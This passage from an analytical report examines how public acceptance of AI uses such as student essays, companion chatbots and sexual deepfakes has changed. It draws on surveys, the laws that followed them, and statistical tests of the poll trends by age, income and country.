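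X first limited the feature to paying subscribers and then, in mid-January, said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily cut off access to Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. In a YouGov poll conducted in January, during these events, 89% of Americans opposed letting AI make sexually explicit content of adults without consent. No earlier poll used the same question, so the result can't show whether the episode strengthened opposition.

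The two figures, 3 million images and 89% opposed, are compatible because a small minority with a free tool can make a practice very common without anyone else changing their mind. If each person involved made ten pictures, 300,000 people, a tiny fraction of X's users, would account for all of them. If the experiments on perceived commonness are right, people who see the pictures could then overestimate how many others approve.

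### Did the law follow opinion?

Laws on copied bodies and voices have all moved towards restriction.

| Date | Place | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Jan 2024 | England and Wales | Sharing a sexual deepfake becomes an offence |
| Feb 2024 | United States | Robocalls with AI voices need the recipient's prior consent |
| Mar 2024 | Tennessee | A person's voice gains protection against unauthorised copying |
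| Sept 2024 | South Korea | Possessing or viewing a sexual deepfake becomes an offence |
| May 2025 | United States | Take It Down Act: publishing one is a federal crime, and platforms must remove it within 48 hours of a request |
| June 2025 | England and Wales | Parliament makes creating or requesting one an offence, in force from February 2026 |
| Dec 2026 | European Union | Ban on AI "nudification" apps begins to apply |

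(The Take It Down Act's duty on platforms began a year after the rest.)

Legislators followed public opinion on sharing non-consensual intimate imagery. Respondents in the ten-country survey of mid-2023 condemned it before most of them had heard of the practice, and the Take It Down Act passed the House of Representatives by 409 votes to 2. Respondents were much less inclined to punish viewing, so South Korea's ban on viewing went further than the public in most countries would have asked for in 2023. A European directive, described in *Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) Abuse* (Matlach, Oehmig and von Bredow, 2026), stays closer to public opinion by requiring member states to criminalise sharing the imagery by 2027 while letting them decide whether to criminalise creating it.

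Voice law also changed quickly after a scandal. The American telecoms regulator issued its ruling on robocalls less than three weeks after calls faking President Biden's voice reached voters in New Hampshire. Matlach and colleagues describe a Danish proposal that goes further than punishing particular uses. It would give people copyright-like control over their own face, voice and body, so that a victim could demand removal as the owner of the likeness, without having to prove harm. Some people object even to fakes that stay private because they feel their image is their own, and the proposal would give that objection legal form.

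It is harder to tell whether law then changes opinion. When Crest surveyed people in England and Wales in April 2025, only 14% knew of the current legislation. This is good evidence that law had not shaped the attitudes Crest measured, since people cannot take their morals from a law they haven't heard of. Science & Technology in Policing's *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes* contrasts the 14% with a new offence of creating deepfakes that the government had introduced that year. But Parliament passed that offence two months after the survey, and it took effect eight months later, so respondents could mainly have known about the older offence of sharing deepfakes. The 14% is therefore no evidence about what the newer offence will do.

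A law can also influence people who have never heard of it. If the EU's ban removes nudify apps from the app stores, a 14-year-old will see fewer of them and may conclude that the practice is rare and shameful. The ban would then work through the descriptive norm, an effect that a survey of legal awareness would not measure.

### Where conduct, rules and approval part company

Conduct, rules and approval agree most closely when students use AI to explain concepts. Most undergraduates do this, most accept it, and many universities supply the tool. The three differ most when students submit text written by a chatbot. Universities still forbid this almost everywhere, yet the share of students who admit it quadrupled in two years, approval rose too, and few offenders face a misconduct panel. The rule has not changed, but students feel less bound by it, which is how Bicchieri would expect a social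 norm to fail.

The law and people's stated attitudes both condemn sexual deepfakes, but a minority defy them. Reports can rise while condemnation stays stable, and condemnation may even cause the rise, since victims come forward more readily when they expect support. Adults who confide in chatbots break no rule. The laws that protect them put duties on companies, not users, so any disapproval comes from other people and will not appear in court records or company logs.

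## How fast acceptability has changed

Between November 2023 and December 2025, the share of British undergraduates who thought it acceptable to hand in unedited AI text rose from 3% to 15%, an average of 5.8 percentage points a year. A yearly rate can be calculated for other surveys only where a pollster has asked the same question of the same kind of people at least twice.

| Behaviour | Group and period | Use, points per year | Acceptability, points per year | Margin on acceptability |
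|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI explains concepts for assessed work | UK undergraduates, Nov 2023–Dec 2025 | +12.0 | −3.8 | ±1.9 |
| AI text in assessed work, edited by the student | UK undergraduates, Nov 2023–Dec 2025 | +5.8 | +2.9 | ±1.6 |
| AI text in assessed work, unedited | UK undergraduates, Nov 2023–Dec 2025 | +4.3 | +5.8 | ±1.1 |
| ChatGPT for any schoolwork | US teenagers, autumn 2023–autumn 2024 | +15 | | |
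| ChatGPT for researching topics | US teenagers, autumn 2023–autumn 2024 | | −1 | ±4 |
| ChatGPT for writing essays | US teenagers, autumn 2023–autumn 2024 | | +3 | ±4 |
| AI companions | | | | |
| Sexual deepfakes | | | | |
| AI dubbing of films | US adults, Oct 2025–Apr 2026 | | +6 | ±9 |
| Re-creating dead actors in films | US adults, Oct 2025–Apr 2026 | | +4 | ±7 |

(The figures come from HEPI, Pew and YouGov respectively. The teenagers had all heard of ChatGPT. The margins assume simple random samples, so the true ones are somewhat wider.)

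Students took up AI much faster than they came to approve of it. Across the six uses that HEPI listed in every wave, use rose by 7.8 points a year and acceptability by 1.1. Approval rose slightly faster than use only for unedited AI text and AI text edited with a digital tool. Approval of unedited AI text rose by 3 points in the first 13 months and by 9 in the next 12.

*From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026) found a similar split at Ulster University in Northern Ireland, where students and staff responded to the same core statements each year from 2024 to 2026, giving 1,665 responses in all. According to Stanford's summary of the paper, familiarity and use grew over that period, but students' opinion of AI's educational value fell significantly in the last year. The results can't go in the table because respondents rated how far they agreed with each statement, and thinking a tool has little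 educational value is not the same as thinking it unacceptable.

Most of the blank cells are blank because pollsters changed their questions or asked them only once. YouGov did repeat its questions on companions, but they were about what respondents would do themselves. General questions about AI are also hard to compare over time. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) looked for comparable items in four Pew surveys between November 2021 and August 2024. Of nine topics, two appeared in three surveys and seven in only two, which was too few for a formal model of the trend.

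The film figures need the most caution because YouGov's two polls were six months apart. Converting the change to a yearly rate doubles both the change and its margin of error. Approval of AI dubbing may have changed by anywhere from a fall of 3 points a year to a rise of 15.

### Testing a five-point fall

Between HEPI's last two waves, students' approval of using AI to explain concepts fell from 63% to 58%, while their approval of using unedited AI text rose from 6% to 15%. Freeman polled 1,041 students for the earlier wave, and Stephenson and Armstrong polled 1,054 for the later one.

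A different 1,041 students would have given slightly different answers. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies from sample to sample for this reason. For a change between two separate samples, it is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. For explaining concepts, this gives

√[(0.63 × 0.37)/1,041 + (0.58 × 0.42)/1,054] = √(0.000224 + 0.000231) = 0.021

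or 2.1 points. The 5-point fall is therefore 2.3 standard errors. Statisticians usually call a change significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, a size that chance alone produces about one time in twenty when nothing has changed. The fall only just passes.

For unedited text, the same formula gives a standard error of 1.3 points, because shares close to zero vary less between samples than shares close to a half. The 9-point rise is 6.8 standard errors, a rise that would almost never happen by chance.

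Rounding alone puts the smaller change in doubt. HEPI publishes whole percentages, so the fall from 63% to 58% could be anywhere from 4 to 6 points before rounding, and a 4-point fall would be only 1.9 standard errors.

HEPI's results also cover six uses. If no opinions had changed and the six answers were independent, there would still be a 26% chance that at least one change would look significant. A simple correction is to divide the one-in-twenty threshold by six, so that a change must exceed 2.6 standard errors to count as significant. The fall for explaining concepts is then no longer significant, but the rise for unedited text and a 7-point fall for summarising articles are.

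The more questions a survey includes, the more changes will look significant by chance. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared Americans' answers on 93 measures of their views about AI in 2021 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT made AI famous. About five changes would have looked significant by chance alone. After correcting for this, nine changes remained significant, including a rise in how threatened people felt by AI. Most attitudes had not measurably changed.

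### Weights and longer lists

Pollsters rarely get a perfect cross-section, so they weight the answers, counting some people as more than one and others as less. This corrects known imbalances but makes the result less precise. If half of HEPI's 1,054 students counted as 1.5 people each and the other half as 0.5, the design effect (the average of the squared weights) would be 1.25, and the sample would be only as informative as 843 unweighted students.

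HEPI gives a margin of error of about 3%, which is what an unweighted sample of that size would have. If weighting raised the sampling variance by more than 43% (a design effect above 1.43), the fall for explaining concepts would no longer be statistically significant. The rise for unedited text would remain significant up to a design effect of nearly 12. The 2023 survey by Pauketat and colleagues had a design effect of 1.05, so both changes would probably remain significant after ordinary weighting.

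A change in how pollsters weight their samples can distort the trend more. In HEPI's first wave, 50% of students aged 25 and over accepted using AI to explain concepts, compared with at least 70% of younger students. If the share of older students in the sample fell by 10 points, overall approval would rise by about 2 points without anyone changing their mind. Freeman lists age among the weights for that wave, but the later reports mention gender, institution type and year of study instead. The later waves also polled only full-time undergraduates, who tend to be younger. These changes would have raised approval in the second wave, so the true fall since 2023 may be larger than the published one.

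The two options HEPI added to its list in 2026 cause a different kind of error, which the standard error doesn't include and a larger sample wouldn't reduce. If they drew 3 points away from "explaining concepts", the real fall would be 2 points, less than one standard error. If they drew 3 points away from "unedited text", the real rise would be 12 points.

HEPI could measure the effect by giving a random half of its respondents the old list and the other half the new one. But to detect a 3-point difference on a popular option, it would need about 2,000 students in each half, for a total of roughly four times its usual sample.

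### New students or changed minds

Some of any change in average approval may come from cohort replacement, in which older groups shrink and newer ones grow. Researchers separate this from people changing their minds by grouping respondents by year of birth or university entry and following each group across surveys. If approval rises within the groups, their members have probably changed their minds. The rest of the change comes from cohort replacement.

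Cohort replacement changes opinion slowly among adults in general. About 1.5% of American adults turned 18 in the past year. Even if they were 40 points more accepting of a behaviour than the people who had died, approval would rise by only 0.6 points a year, or less than 2 points in three years. A 10-point rise in that time would have to come mostly from people changing their minds.

Students turn over much faster, with about a third of those on three-year degrees arriving each year. But turnover can't easily explain why approval of unedited text rose from 6% to 15%. If continuing students had kept their views, 33% of new students would have to approve of it, compared with 6% of continuing students. So some continuing students probably changed their answers, unless the two samples differed in some other way.

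The cause of the fall in approval of using AI to explain concepts is less clear. Replacement could account for all of it only if 48% of newcomers approved, compared with 63% of other students. Stephenson and Armstrong found that the share of students who had used AI at school rose from 44% to 51% in a year, so newcomers do have different experience. HEPI could test whether replacement explains the fall by comparing first-years in one wave with second-years in the next, who are a different sample of the same intake.

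### Following the same people

Only a panel study can show whether people who change an answer stick with the new one. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tested two accounts of how people form opinions. In one, people update their views over time, so a change tends to last. In the other, they settle on a view early in life and their answers vary around it.

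The two accounts make different predictions when the same people answer a question three times. If people update their views, their second answer should predict the third better than their first does, but if their views are settled, both answers should predict it equally well. Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed the same adults three times over four years between 2006 and 2014.

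One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If these changes had all been random fluctuations, about 129 people would have given the new answer again at the third interview. Since 147 did, only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good.

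For most of the 183 questions, lasting change affected less than 1% of people, and it never affected more than 5%. About 40% of the questions showed no evidence of lasting change. Support for legalising marijuana grew mainly because younger generations replaced older ones.

This makes a 9-point rise in a single year look extraordinary. Either AI-written text is an unusual topic or some of the rise is temporary and the next HEPI survey will reverse it. There is good reason to think the topic is unusual, since Kiley and Vaisey found more lasting change in several circumstances that apply to AI. On some questions, people under 30 changed more than older people. Confidence in the US government's executive branch changed when the president did, because the question then referred to someone else. "AI text" likewise referred to better text in 2025 than in 2023. People also revised their views on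 gay rights, which politicians and the media were debating heavily at the time.

Their method also doesn't count a change as updating if everybody's views move by the same amount in the same direction, because the model treats this as a shift in the average. A new technology that alarmed or reassured a whole population might produce such a shift.

Sociologists also disagree about how stable adult views are. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six long-running panels and argues that short panels miss changes that follow major life events. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes much of the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change rather than how much.

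### Panels of AI users

Panel studies of AI are few and small. *A longitudinal study on artificial intelligence adoption* (Polyportis, 2024) surveyed 222 students in the Netherlands twice, eight months apart. All of them had used ChatGPT by the first survey. On a scale from 1 to 7, their use of it for their studies fell from 3.67 to 3.05 and their trust in it from 3.84 to 3.08. They also found it less creepy (2.81 to 2.34). If that last result is right, people can become more comfortable with a technology while using it less, so declining unease is a poor sign of adoption.

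However, students who used ChatGPT more than others in the first survey tended to use it less than others in the second, with a correlation of −0.25. This is odd because people's habits usually carry over, so the correlation should be positive. The minus sign isn't a misprint, because the other published statistics work out only if the correlation is negative. One possible explanation is that answers from the two surveys were matched to the wrong people. If so, the group averages would still be sound, but the study's conclusions about why individuals changed would not.

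*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed 114 adults from summer 2024 to August 2025. The more strongly people were drawn to AI in 2024, whether for practical help, fun, company or escape, the more problematic use they reported a year later. Problematic use meant use that is hard to control and gets in the way of the rest of life. The link was especially strong for people who turned to AI to manage their feelings. The researchers measured problematic use only at the end, so the study can't show whether it had risen. The participants were also not typical users, because they had all taken part in a five-week experiment in 2024 in which many of them had to talk to a chatbot every day about personal matters.

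Panel studies can also mislead when people drop out. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) reports on annual interviews about AI with museum staff and others from 2023 to 2026. The group shrank from 23 to 19, losing its only two collection researchers, one of whom had been among AI's strongest critics. The remaining group seemed less resistant to AI, but this may be partly because a critic had left. Repeated interviews may also encourage people to tell a tidy story of personal growth.

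People who join a study late cause a similar problem. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, found that daily AI use at a German university campus rose from 11 of 21 people to 22 of 23 in six months. But 36 people took part in the wave in between, so the first and last groups may not be the same people.

These panels mostly measured trust in AI or how people used it. None is large enough to detect a change of a few points in acceptability, so it is still unknown whether people come to approve of AI after they start using it.

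### When the sample changes source

A trend built from different polls, rather than one repeated survey, can be badly wrong, as Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) show in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. They work at the Sentience Institute, an American think tank that studies moral concern for animals and AI. In late 2024 they gave the same questionnaire to 1,510 Americans on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and to 1,099 recruited by Ipsos and other panels to match the census.

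The Prolific and census-matched samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. For example, 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the census-matched sample. Prolific users were also more likely to have had a conversation with an AI (64% against 29%), even though the researchers had chosen Prolific's "representative sample" option.

Weighting would not have removed the difference. Pauketat and colleagues found that age, sex, income, politics and experience of AI together explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern for AI. On some other measures, these characteristics predicted a gap in the opposite direction. People who sign up for paid surveys evidently differ in ways the researchers did not measure.

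In the census-matched series, support for the ban was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Replacing the 2024 figure with the one from Prolific would have turned the 4-point rise since 2023 into a 5-point fall.

The 9-point gap between the sources is as large as the biggest change in approval that HEPI has recorded between two waves by the same pollster. Nobody polled students through HEPI's first pollster, UCAS, and its second, Savanta, at the same time, so the size of any gap between their results is unknown. The change from December 2024 to December 2025 is therefore the better guide to speed, although it covers only one year. Polyportis also recruited through Prolific, but avoided this problem by comparing the same people over time. It is unclear whether other students changed in the same way.

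### Online dating, IVF and interracial marriage

Earlier changes in what Americans accepted were mostly slower. The Pew Research Center found that the share of internet users who thought online dating was a good way to meet people rose from 44% in 2005 to 59% in 2013, or 1.9 points a year. In August 1978, weeks after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), Gallup found that 60% of Americans favoured the procedure. In 2024, 82% told Gallup that IVF was morally acceptable. The questions differ, but the results suggest a rise of about half a point a year.

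Moral change without a new technology can be slow too. Kiley and Vaisey note that over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972. Three decades later the view was so rare that the General Social Survey stopped asking about it, which implies that support fell by little more than one percentage point a year.

British students' approval of unedited AI text has risen about three times as fast as approval of online dating did. At its average pace since 2023, it would rise from 15% to 50% in about six years, compared with 18 years at the pace of online dating. But the older figures describe adults of all ages over many years, and a long average hides any short bursts of faster change. HEPI's figures cover only two years and describe young people in a population that turns over every three years. Approval of using AI to explain concepts has fallen from an initial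 66%, so not every use of a new tool gains approval as online dating and IVF did.

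## Which groups change first

Young adults took up AI before older adults, but they don't approve of it more, and on some questions they are the most critical group. So although students quickly came to accept AI-written text, we can't conclude that the young change first and everyone else follows. Rainie and Husser make this prediction about AI companions, whose users they call "harbingers of the future for larger segments of the population", but their prediction covers approval as well as use.

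### Young adults use chatbots more and criticise them more

Pew's two 2026 surveys of Americans allow a comparison of use and opinion by age. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) gives the opinions about loneliness, and *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives the figures for support and companionship. The other rows come from Gottfried and colleagues.

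| US adults, 2026 (%) | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 66 | 61 | 42 | 23 |
| Use them for emotional support or advice | 20 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Use them for companionship | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Think chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness | 49 | 40 | 36 | 32 |
| Think chatbots help those people | 23 | 23 | 19 | 11 |
| Not sure | 15 | 25 | 29 | 40 |
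| Expect AI to affect society negatively | 48 | 39 | 38 | 35 |
| Expect AI to affect society positively | 14 | 17 | 18 | 15 |

The claim that others follow the young holds for AI use, at least up to the age of 50. People in their thirties and forties have nearly caught up with those under 30, and over the past year ChatGPT use rose in every age group except the youngest. Older people may not catch up to the same extent. Among all adults who don't use chatbots, 40% say they are not at all likely to start in the next 12 months, and only 5% say they are very or extremely likely to.

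About 20% of adults under 30 get emotional support from chatbots, and 49% say that chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness. These could be entirely different people, since the two shares add up to only 69%, but some people probably belong to both groups. For example, someone might think a chatbot helped her through a bad week but worry about people who have nobody else.

The 49% figure also makes young adults look more pessimistic than they are. They are as likely as any group to say that chatbots help lonely people, and the main difference between them and older groups on this question is that fewer of them are unsure. Among those who chose either "hurt" or "help", 68% of the under-30s chose "hurt", compared with 63% of people aged 30 to 49, 65% of those aged 50 to 64 and 74% of those over 65.

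Under-30s are, however, more negative about AI's effect on society. Of those who expected a mainly good or mainly bad effect, 77% expected a bad one, compared with about 70% in each older group.

Some young critics of AI also use it. Pew Research Center's *Unlike older Americans, adults under 30 are just as likely to think* (2026) reports how chatbot users think the tools affect their creativity. Dividing its figures by the share of each age group that uses chatbots gives the percentage of users who say chatbots hurt their creativity: about 30% of those under 30, 23% of those aged 30 to 49, 17% of those aged 50 to 64 and 9% of those over 65.

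Teenagers are more hopeful about AI than people in their twenties. In autumn 2025, McClain and colleagues found that 31% of Americans aged 13 to 17 expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 26% expected a negative one. In a separate survey, only 14% of people in their twenties expected a positive effect. The surveys were about five months apart and used different panels, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A forecast that treats "the young" as one group would miss this difference.

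### The turn against AI began with the under-30s

The share of Americans who say AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Bentley University and Gallup surveys reported in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). In 2026, 52% said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 9% said it does more good.

Adults under 30 became more negative about AI in 2025, while the country as a whole was still becoming more positive. In 2023 only 30% of them thought AI did more harm than good, ten points below the national figure, and in 2024 the share was 27%. It rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, and the 11-point rise in 2026 was the largest in any age group.

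Young adults turned against AI a year before the country as a whole did. They may have influenced others to disapprove of it, or older people may have reacted later to the same events.

Cohort replacement can't explain the shift. Ages 18 to 29 cover twelve birth years, two of which are replaced every two years. For newcomers alone to raise the share who think AI harmful from 27% to 47%, about 147% of them would have to hold that view. Unless the samples differed in some other way, many people who were in this age group in 2024 changed their minds.

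The share of under-30s with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also fell, from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share among all adults fell from 31% to 27%. Under-30s remained less likely than adults overall to expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs, but the gap narrowed as their share rose from 62% to 75% and the national share rose from 73% to 79%. Fear for their careers may be one reason young adults have become less positive about AI more generally, since many of them are looking for a first job.

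The share of Americans who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. Over the same period, both familiarity with AI and negative views of it grew in every age group.

### How much the general mood explains

Pew's February 2026 survey found similar pessimism. Only 16% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one, 31% expected equal amounts of both, and 13% were unsure. If people have turned against AI in general, approval of one use may fall for reasons unrelated to that use.

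A general mood should push opinions about every use in the same direction, and they have not all moved together. Approval of most film uses rose slightly between October 2025 and April 2026. Americans under 30 became more comfortable with AI therapists over roughly the period in which they soured on AI. Approval among British undergraduates fell for having AI explain concepts but rose for handing in its text unedited. (American polls may be a poor guide to the mood of British students, but no single mood could produce both changes.)

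Growing pessimism about AI also looks too weak to explain the largest falls in acceptance. If people who think AI does more harm than good are 30 points less likely than everyone else to accept AI narration in films, an 8-point rise in the share who hold that view would lower acceptance of narration by 0.30 × 8, or 2.4 points. The share of Americans who see AI as a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points in a year, so something about music must have mattered as well.

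Worsening opinion of AI in general could explain more of the 8-point rise in strong concern about AI and mental health, but it could explain all of it only if almost everyone whose opinion worsened also developed that concern. The influence may also run the other way, with news about chatbots and suicide, or about Grok's fake bikini pictures, making people think worse of AI as a whole.

Pollsters could test this by asking the same people every year whether they think AI is harmful and whether they approve of a particular use. If approval falls equally among those who think AI is harmful and those who don't, the general mood about AI is not the cause. If approval falls only because more people have come to think AI is harmful, the mood could explain the whole decline.

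Women have nearly caught up with men in using chatbots, but they are still more pessimistic about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that men were 11 points more likely than women to have used one in 2024. By February 2026, 50% of men and 47% of women had. However, 43% of women expected AI to harm society and 11% expected it to help, compared with 36% and 22% of men. Use and optimism do go together when people are compared by income. People in upper-income households are more likely than those in lower-income ones to use chatbots (66% compared with 41%) and to expect a positive effect (23% compared with 14%).

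### Men who accept sexual deepfakes

In their survey of England and Wales, Desroches and colleagues found that people who thought sexual deepfakes acceptable were more likely to be men under 45, watch pornography, feel positive about AI and hold views aligned with misogyny.

These traits overlap, because young men watch more pornography than most other people. Pornography use or attitudes to women may therefore explain part of the age difference. People under 45 are also more likely to have come across deepfakes, so the effects of age and exposure are hard to separate.

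Misogyny is much older than deepfake technology, which suggests that some men who accept sexual deepfakes were ready to do so before they had seen one. If so, they are a poor example of a group that "changes first", because the technology may have given them a new way to express their attitudes to women without changing those attitudes.

Exposure to sexual deepfakes also means different things to men and women. Most targets are women, and women are more likely to worry that someone will make a deepfake of them. A man can treat such an image as entertainment, while a woman who sees the same image may think she could be next. Even if men and women see these images equally often, there is no reason to expect their opinions to converge.

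Willingness to make deepfakes in general is more widespread. Turner reports for the technology news site DIGIT that almost one in six people in the same survey had made a deepfake of some kind or said they would, rising to a third in the age group where this was most common. These figures cover jokes and political clips as well as sexual images, so they are a better measure of who is comfortable with the tools than of who would abuse them.

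Pornography use also predicts openness to AI companions. Wang and Toscano found that, among Americans under 40, heavy pornography users were the group most open to AI romance and friendship. Yet 55% of under-40s in that survey found AI threatening or concerning, so only a minority of young adults were open to AI intimacy.

### Schoolwork: race, income and subject

Among American teenagers, those from poorer families and those who are Black or Hispanic rely most on chatbots for schoolwork. The table shows this alongside the share of parents who would be okay with their teen getting this kind of help, using figures from McClain and colleagues.

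| Group, autumn 2025 (%) | Teens who do all or most schoolwork with a chatbot's help | Parents okay with help for schoolwork |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 18 | 66 |
| Hispanic | 16 | 60 |
| White | 6 | 54 |
| Household income under $30,000 | 20 | 59 |
| $30,000 to $74,999 | 15 | 55 |
| $75,000 or more | 7 | 59 |

Racial groups with higher use also have higher parental approval, but this pattern doesn't hold across income groups. Teenagers in the poorest households are almost three times as likely as those in the richest to do most of their schoolwork with a chatbot, but their parents are no more approving. Poorer families may have less access to tutors, or parents with less time to help, in which case their teenagers' heavy use reflects need more than a looser view of cheating.

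Poorer parents may also know less about their teens' chatbot use. Among parents in households earning under $30,000, 42% say their teen uses chatbots and 43% have talked to their teen about them. In households earning $75,000 or more, the figures are 54% and 56%.

The pattern is different for emotional support from chatbots. Among parents in the poorest households, 30% would be okay with their teen getting it, compared with 18% in the richest. Black teenagers are the most likely to have used a chatbot this way (21%, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 8% of White teenagers), and Black parents are the most accepting of it.

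The class divide is reversed at British universities. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 59% of undergraduates from professional, managerial and other non-manual households had used AI to generate text during the academic year, compared with 51% of those from manual or unemployed households. The gaps were similar for writing code and analysing data. Some of the contrast comes from the questions, since HEPI asked whether students used AI at all and Pew asked how much of their schoolwork they did with it. Better-off American adults are also more likely to use chatbots, so wealth seems to make people more likely to try AI, even though poorer teenagers are more likely to depend on it.

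British students' views of AI also differ by subject. Only 25% of arts and humanities students think AI-generated content would get a good grade in their subject, compared with 42% of all students. Arts and humanities students are the most likely to disagree that AI skills are essential to thrive today (21%, compared with 16% in science, technology, engineering and maths, 11% in social sciences and 8% in health).

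The divide between subjects begins before university. About 41% of arts and humanities students had experience of generative AI from school, compared with 59% in the sciences. *What incoming students actually know about AI*, from the British university-teaching charity Advance HE, puts use at entry at 41.6% in humanities and liberal arts and 36.8% in languages, against an average of 60.6%. Men used it somewhat more than women.

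These figures measure how much students use AI and how useful they find it. An English student who thinks a chatbot writes poor essays may have no moral objection to someone else handing one in. HEPI's report does not break acceptability down by subject, so it can't show whether science students, who use AI more, also find it more acceptable.

### Companions: age, sex and country

AI companion use is about as common among people aged 30 to 49 as among younger adults, but much less common after 50. Using the broad Elon definition, which counts entertainment, Rainie and Husser classed 36% of internet users aged 18 to 29 as companion users, 38% of those aged 30 to 49, 17% of those aged 50 to 64 and 14% of those over 65. Pew asked more narrowly about companionship and also found similar rates in the two younger groups, with 7% under 30 and 6% between 30 and 49. If companion users are an early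 sign of how norms will change, many of the people changing first are already middle-aged.

Whether men or women lead depends on the definition of companion use. Elon classed 30% of men and 24% of women as companion users. Pew found no gender difference in use for companionship, but women were slightly more likely than men to seek emotional support. Men are more likely to use chatbots for fun, which may be why they lead in Elon's count.

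Young Britons have the same mixture of familiarity and distrust as young Americans. Quinn reports a YouGov survey in which 26% of adults aged 18 to 34 were familiar with AI companions, compared with 8% of those aged 55 and over. Yet the younger group were less likely than other generations to trust AI as a companion.

Differences between countries are larger than most differences between age groups. In the YouGov survey of six economies reported by Dawn, 50% of people in Indonesia thought AI companions would improve connection and sexual wellbeing in the next decade. The share was 34% in Hong Kong, 24% in Japan, 20% in the United States, 15% in Germany and 9% in Britain. The question covered AI companions ranging from chatbots to sex dolls.

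Across the six economies, people aged 25 to 34 were more enthusiastic than those aged 18 to 24, with 38% agreeing compared with 32%. Some of the 41-point gap between Indonesia and Britain may come from who answers online polls, because respondents tend to be younger and more urban in countries where fewer people are online. Translation could also matter. But the gap is so wide that neither is likely to explain all of it.

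A similar difference appears within the United States. Asian adults were the only group in Kikuchi and colleagues' survey more likely to say that chatbots help lonely people (37%) than that they hurt them (25%). Among White adults, 16% said they help and 43% said they hurt. Asian adults are also more likely to use chatbots (70%, against 49% of all adults), so the difference could come from culture, use or both. The figures for Asian adults cover only English speakers.

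None of this shows that Britain will come to resemble Indonesia, since the figures for the two countries come from a single survey.

### Why users approve more than non-users

Eriksson and colleagues' study of 100 AI applications found that people who use an application tend to find it more acceptable than non-users do. Use may change people's minds, and people who already approve may be the first to start. A less discussed possibility is that people who dislike an application stop using it and are then counted as non-users. Suppose 100 people try a companion app and 60 like it. If the other 40 stop using it, every user in a later survey will approve of it, even if nobody's opinion changed after the first day.

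Adjusting for age, income and politics doesn't rule out the possibility that people already viewed AI differently before they tried it. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own analysis of Pew data.

There is some evidence that people who approve of AI start using it first. *Augmenting Coaching with GenAI* (2025), a survey of professional coaches, found that favourable attitudes strongly predicted use among coaches who thought AI had made little impact so far, but not among those who thought its impact was already high. The proposed explanation is that enthusiasts adopt a tool early and others join once it is obviously useful. If that is right, the gap in approval between users and non-users should shrink as a technology spreads.

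Among British undergraduates, approval of AI tutoring did not rise as more of them tried it, so use seems to have changed few minds. But experiments show that use has some effect. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to talk about it with a human or an AI. They then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of that choice.

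People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI, so existing preferences shaped the experience. But talking to the AI also made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had wanted a human.

The researchers also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people had daily five-minute conversations with an AI. The share who would rather discuss personal matters with an AI than with a human rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, but only conversations that turned personal had this effect. People who use chatbots only for tasks such as finding recipes may therefore never come to prefer them for personal matters.

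*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found something similar for ordinary tasks. People assigned to do the first tasks with AI were more likely than a control group to use it on later tasks, when they could choose.

In both cases the outcome measured was what people themselves wanted to do. A person can return to a chatbot because it is easy and still think it a bad habit. The panel study by Suh and colleagues suggests that this happens. Its participants reported more dependence on AI over time, while both their positive and negative attitudes to it weakened, from 3.84 to 3.65 and from 3.45 to 3.17 respectively on a five-point scale. The study had no comparison group, so wider changes in opinion could have produced the same result.

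### Designs that can tell the two apart

The simplest improvement on a single survey is to ask the same people about use and approval twice, and see which change comes first. Researchers call this a cross-lagged panel model. In its basic form it has two equations:

approval<sub>2</sub> = a + b × approval<sub>1</sub> + c × use<sub>1</sub>

use<sub>2</sub> = d + e × use<sub>1</sub> + f × approval<sub>1</sub>

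The numbers 1 and 2 mark the first and second survey. If c is above zero, people who were using AI at the first survey became more approving than others who had started with the same opinion. If f is above zero, people who approved at the first survey went on to use AI more than others who had started with the same level of use. Both can be true. *Tailored to you* (2026) recommends this design after finding that people felt closer to a chatbot and told it more over successive sessions, without establishing whether one led to the other.

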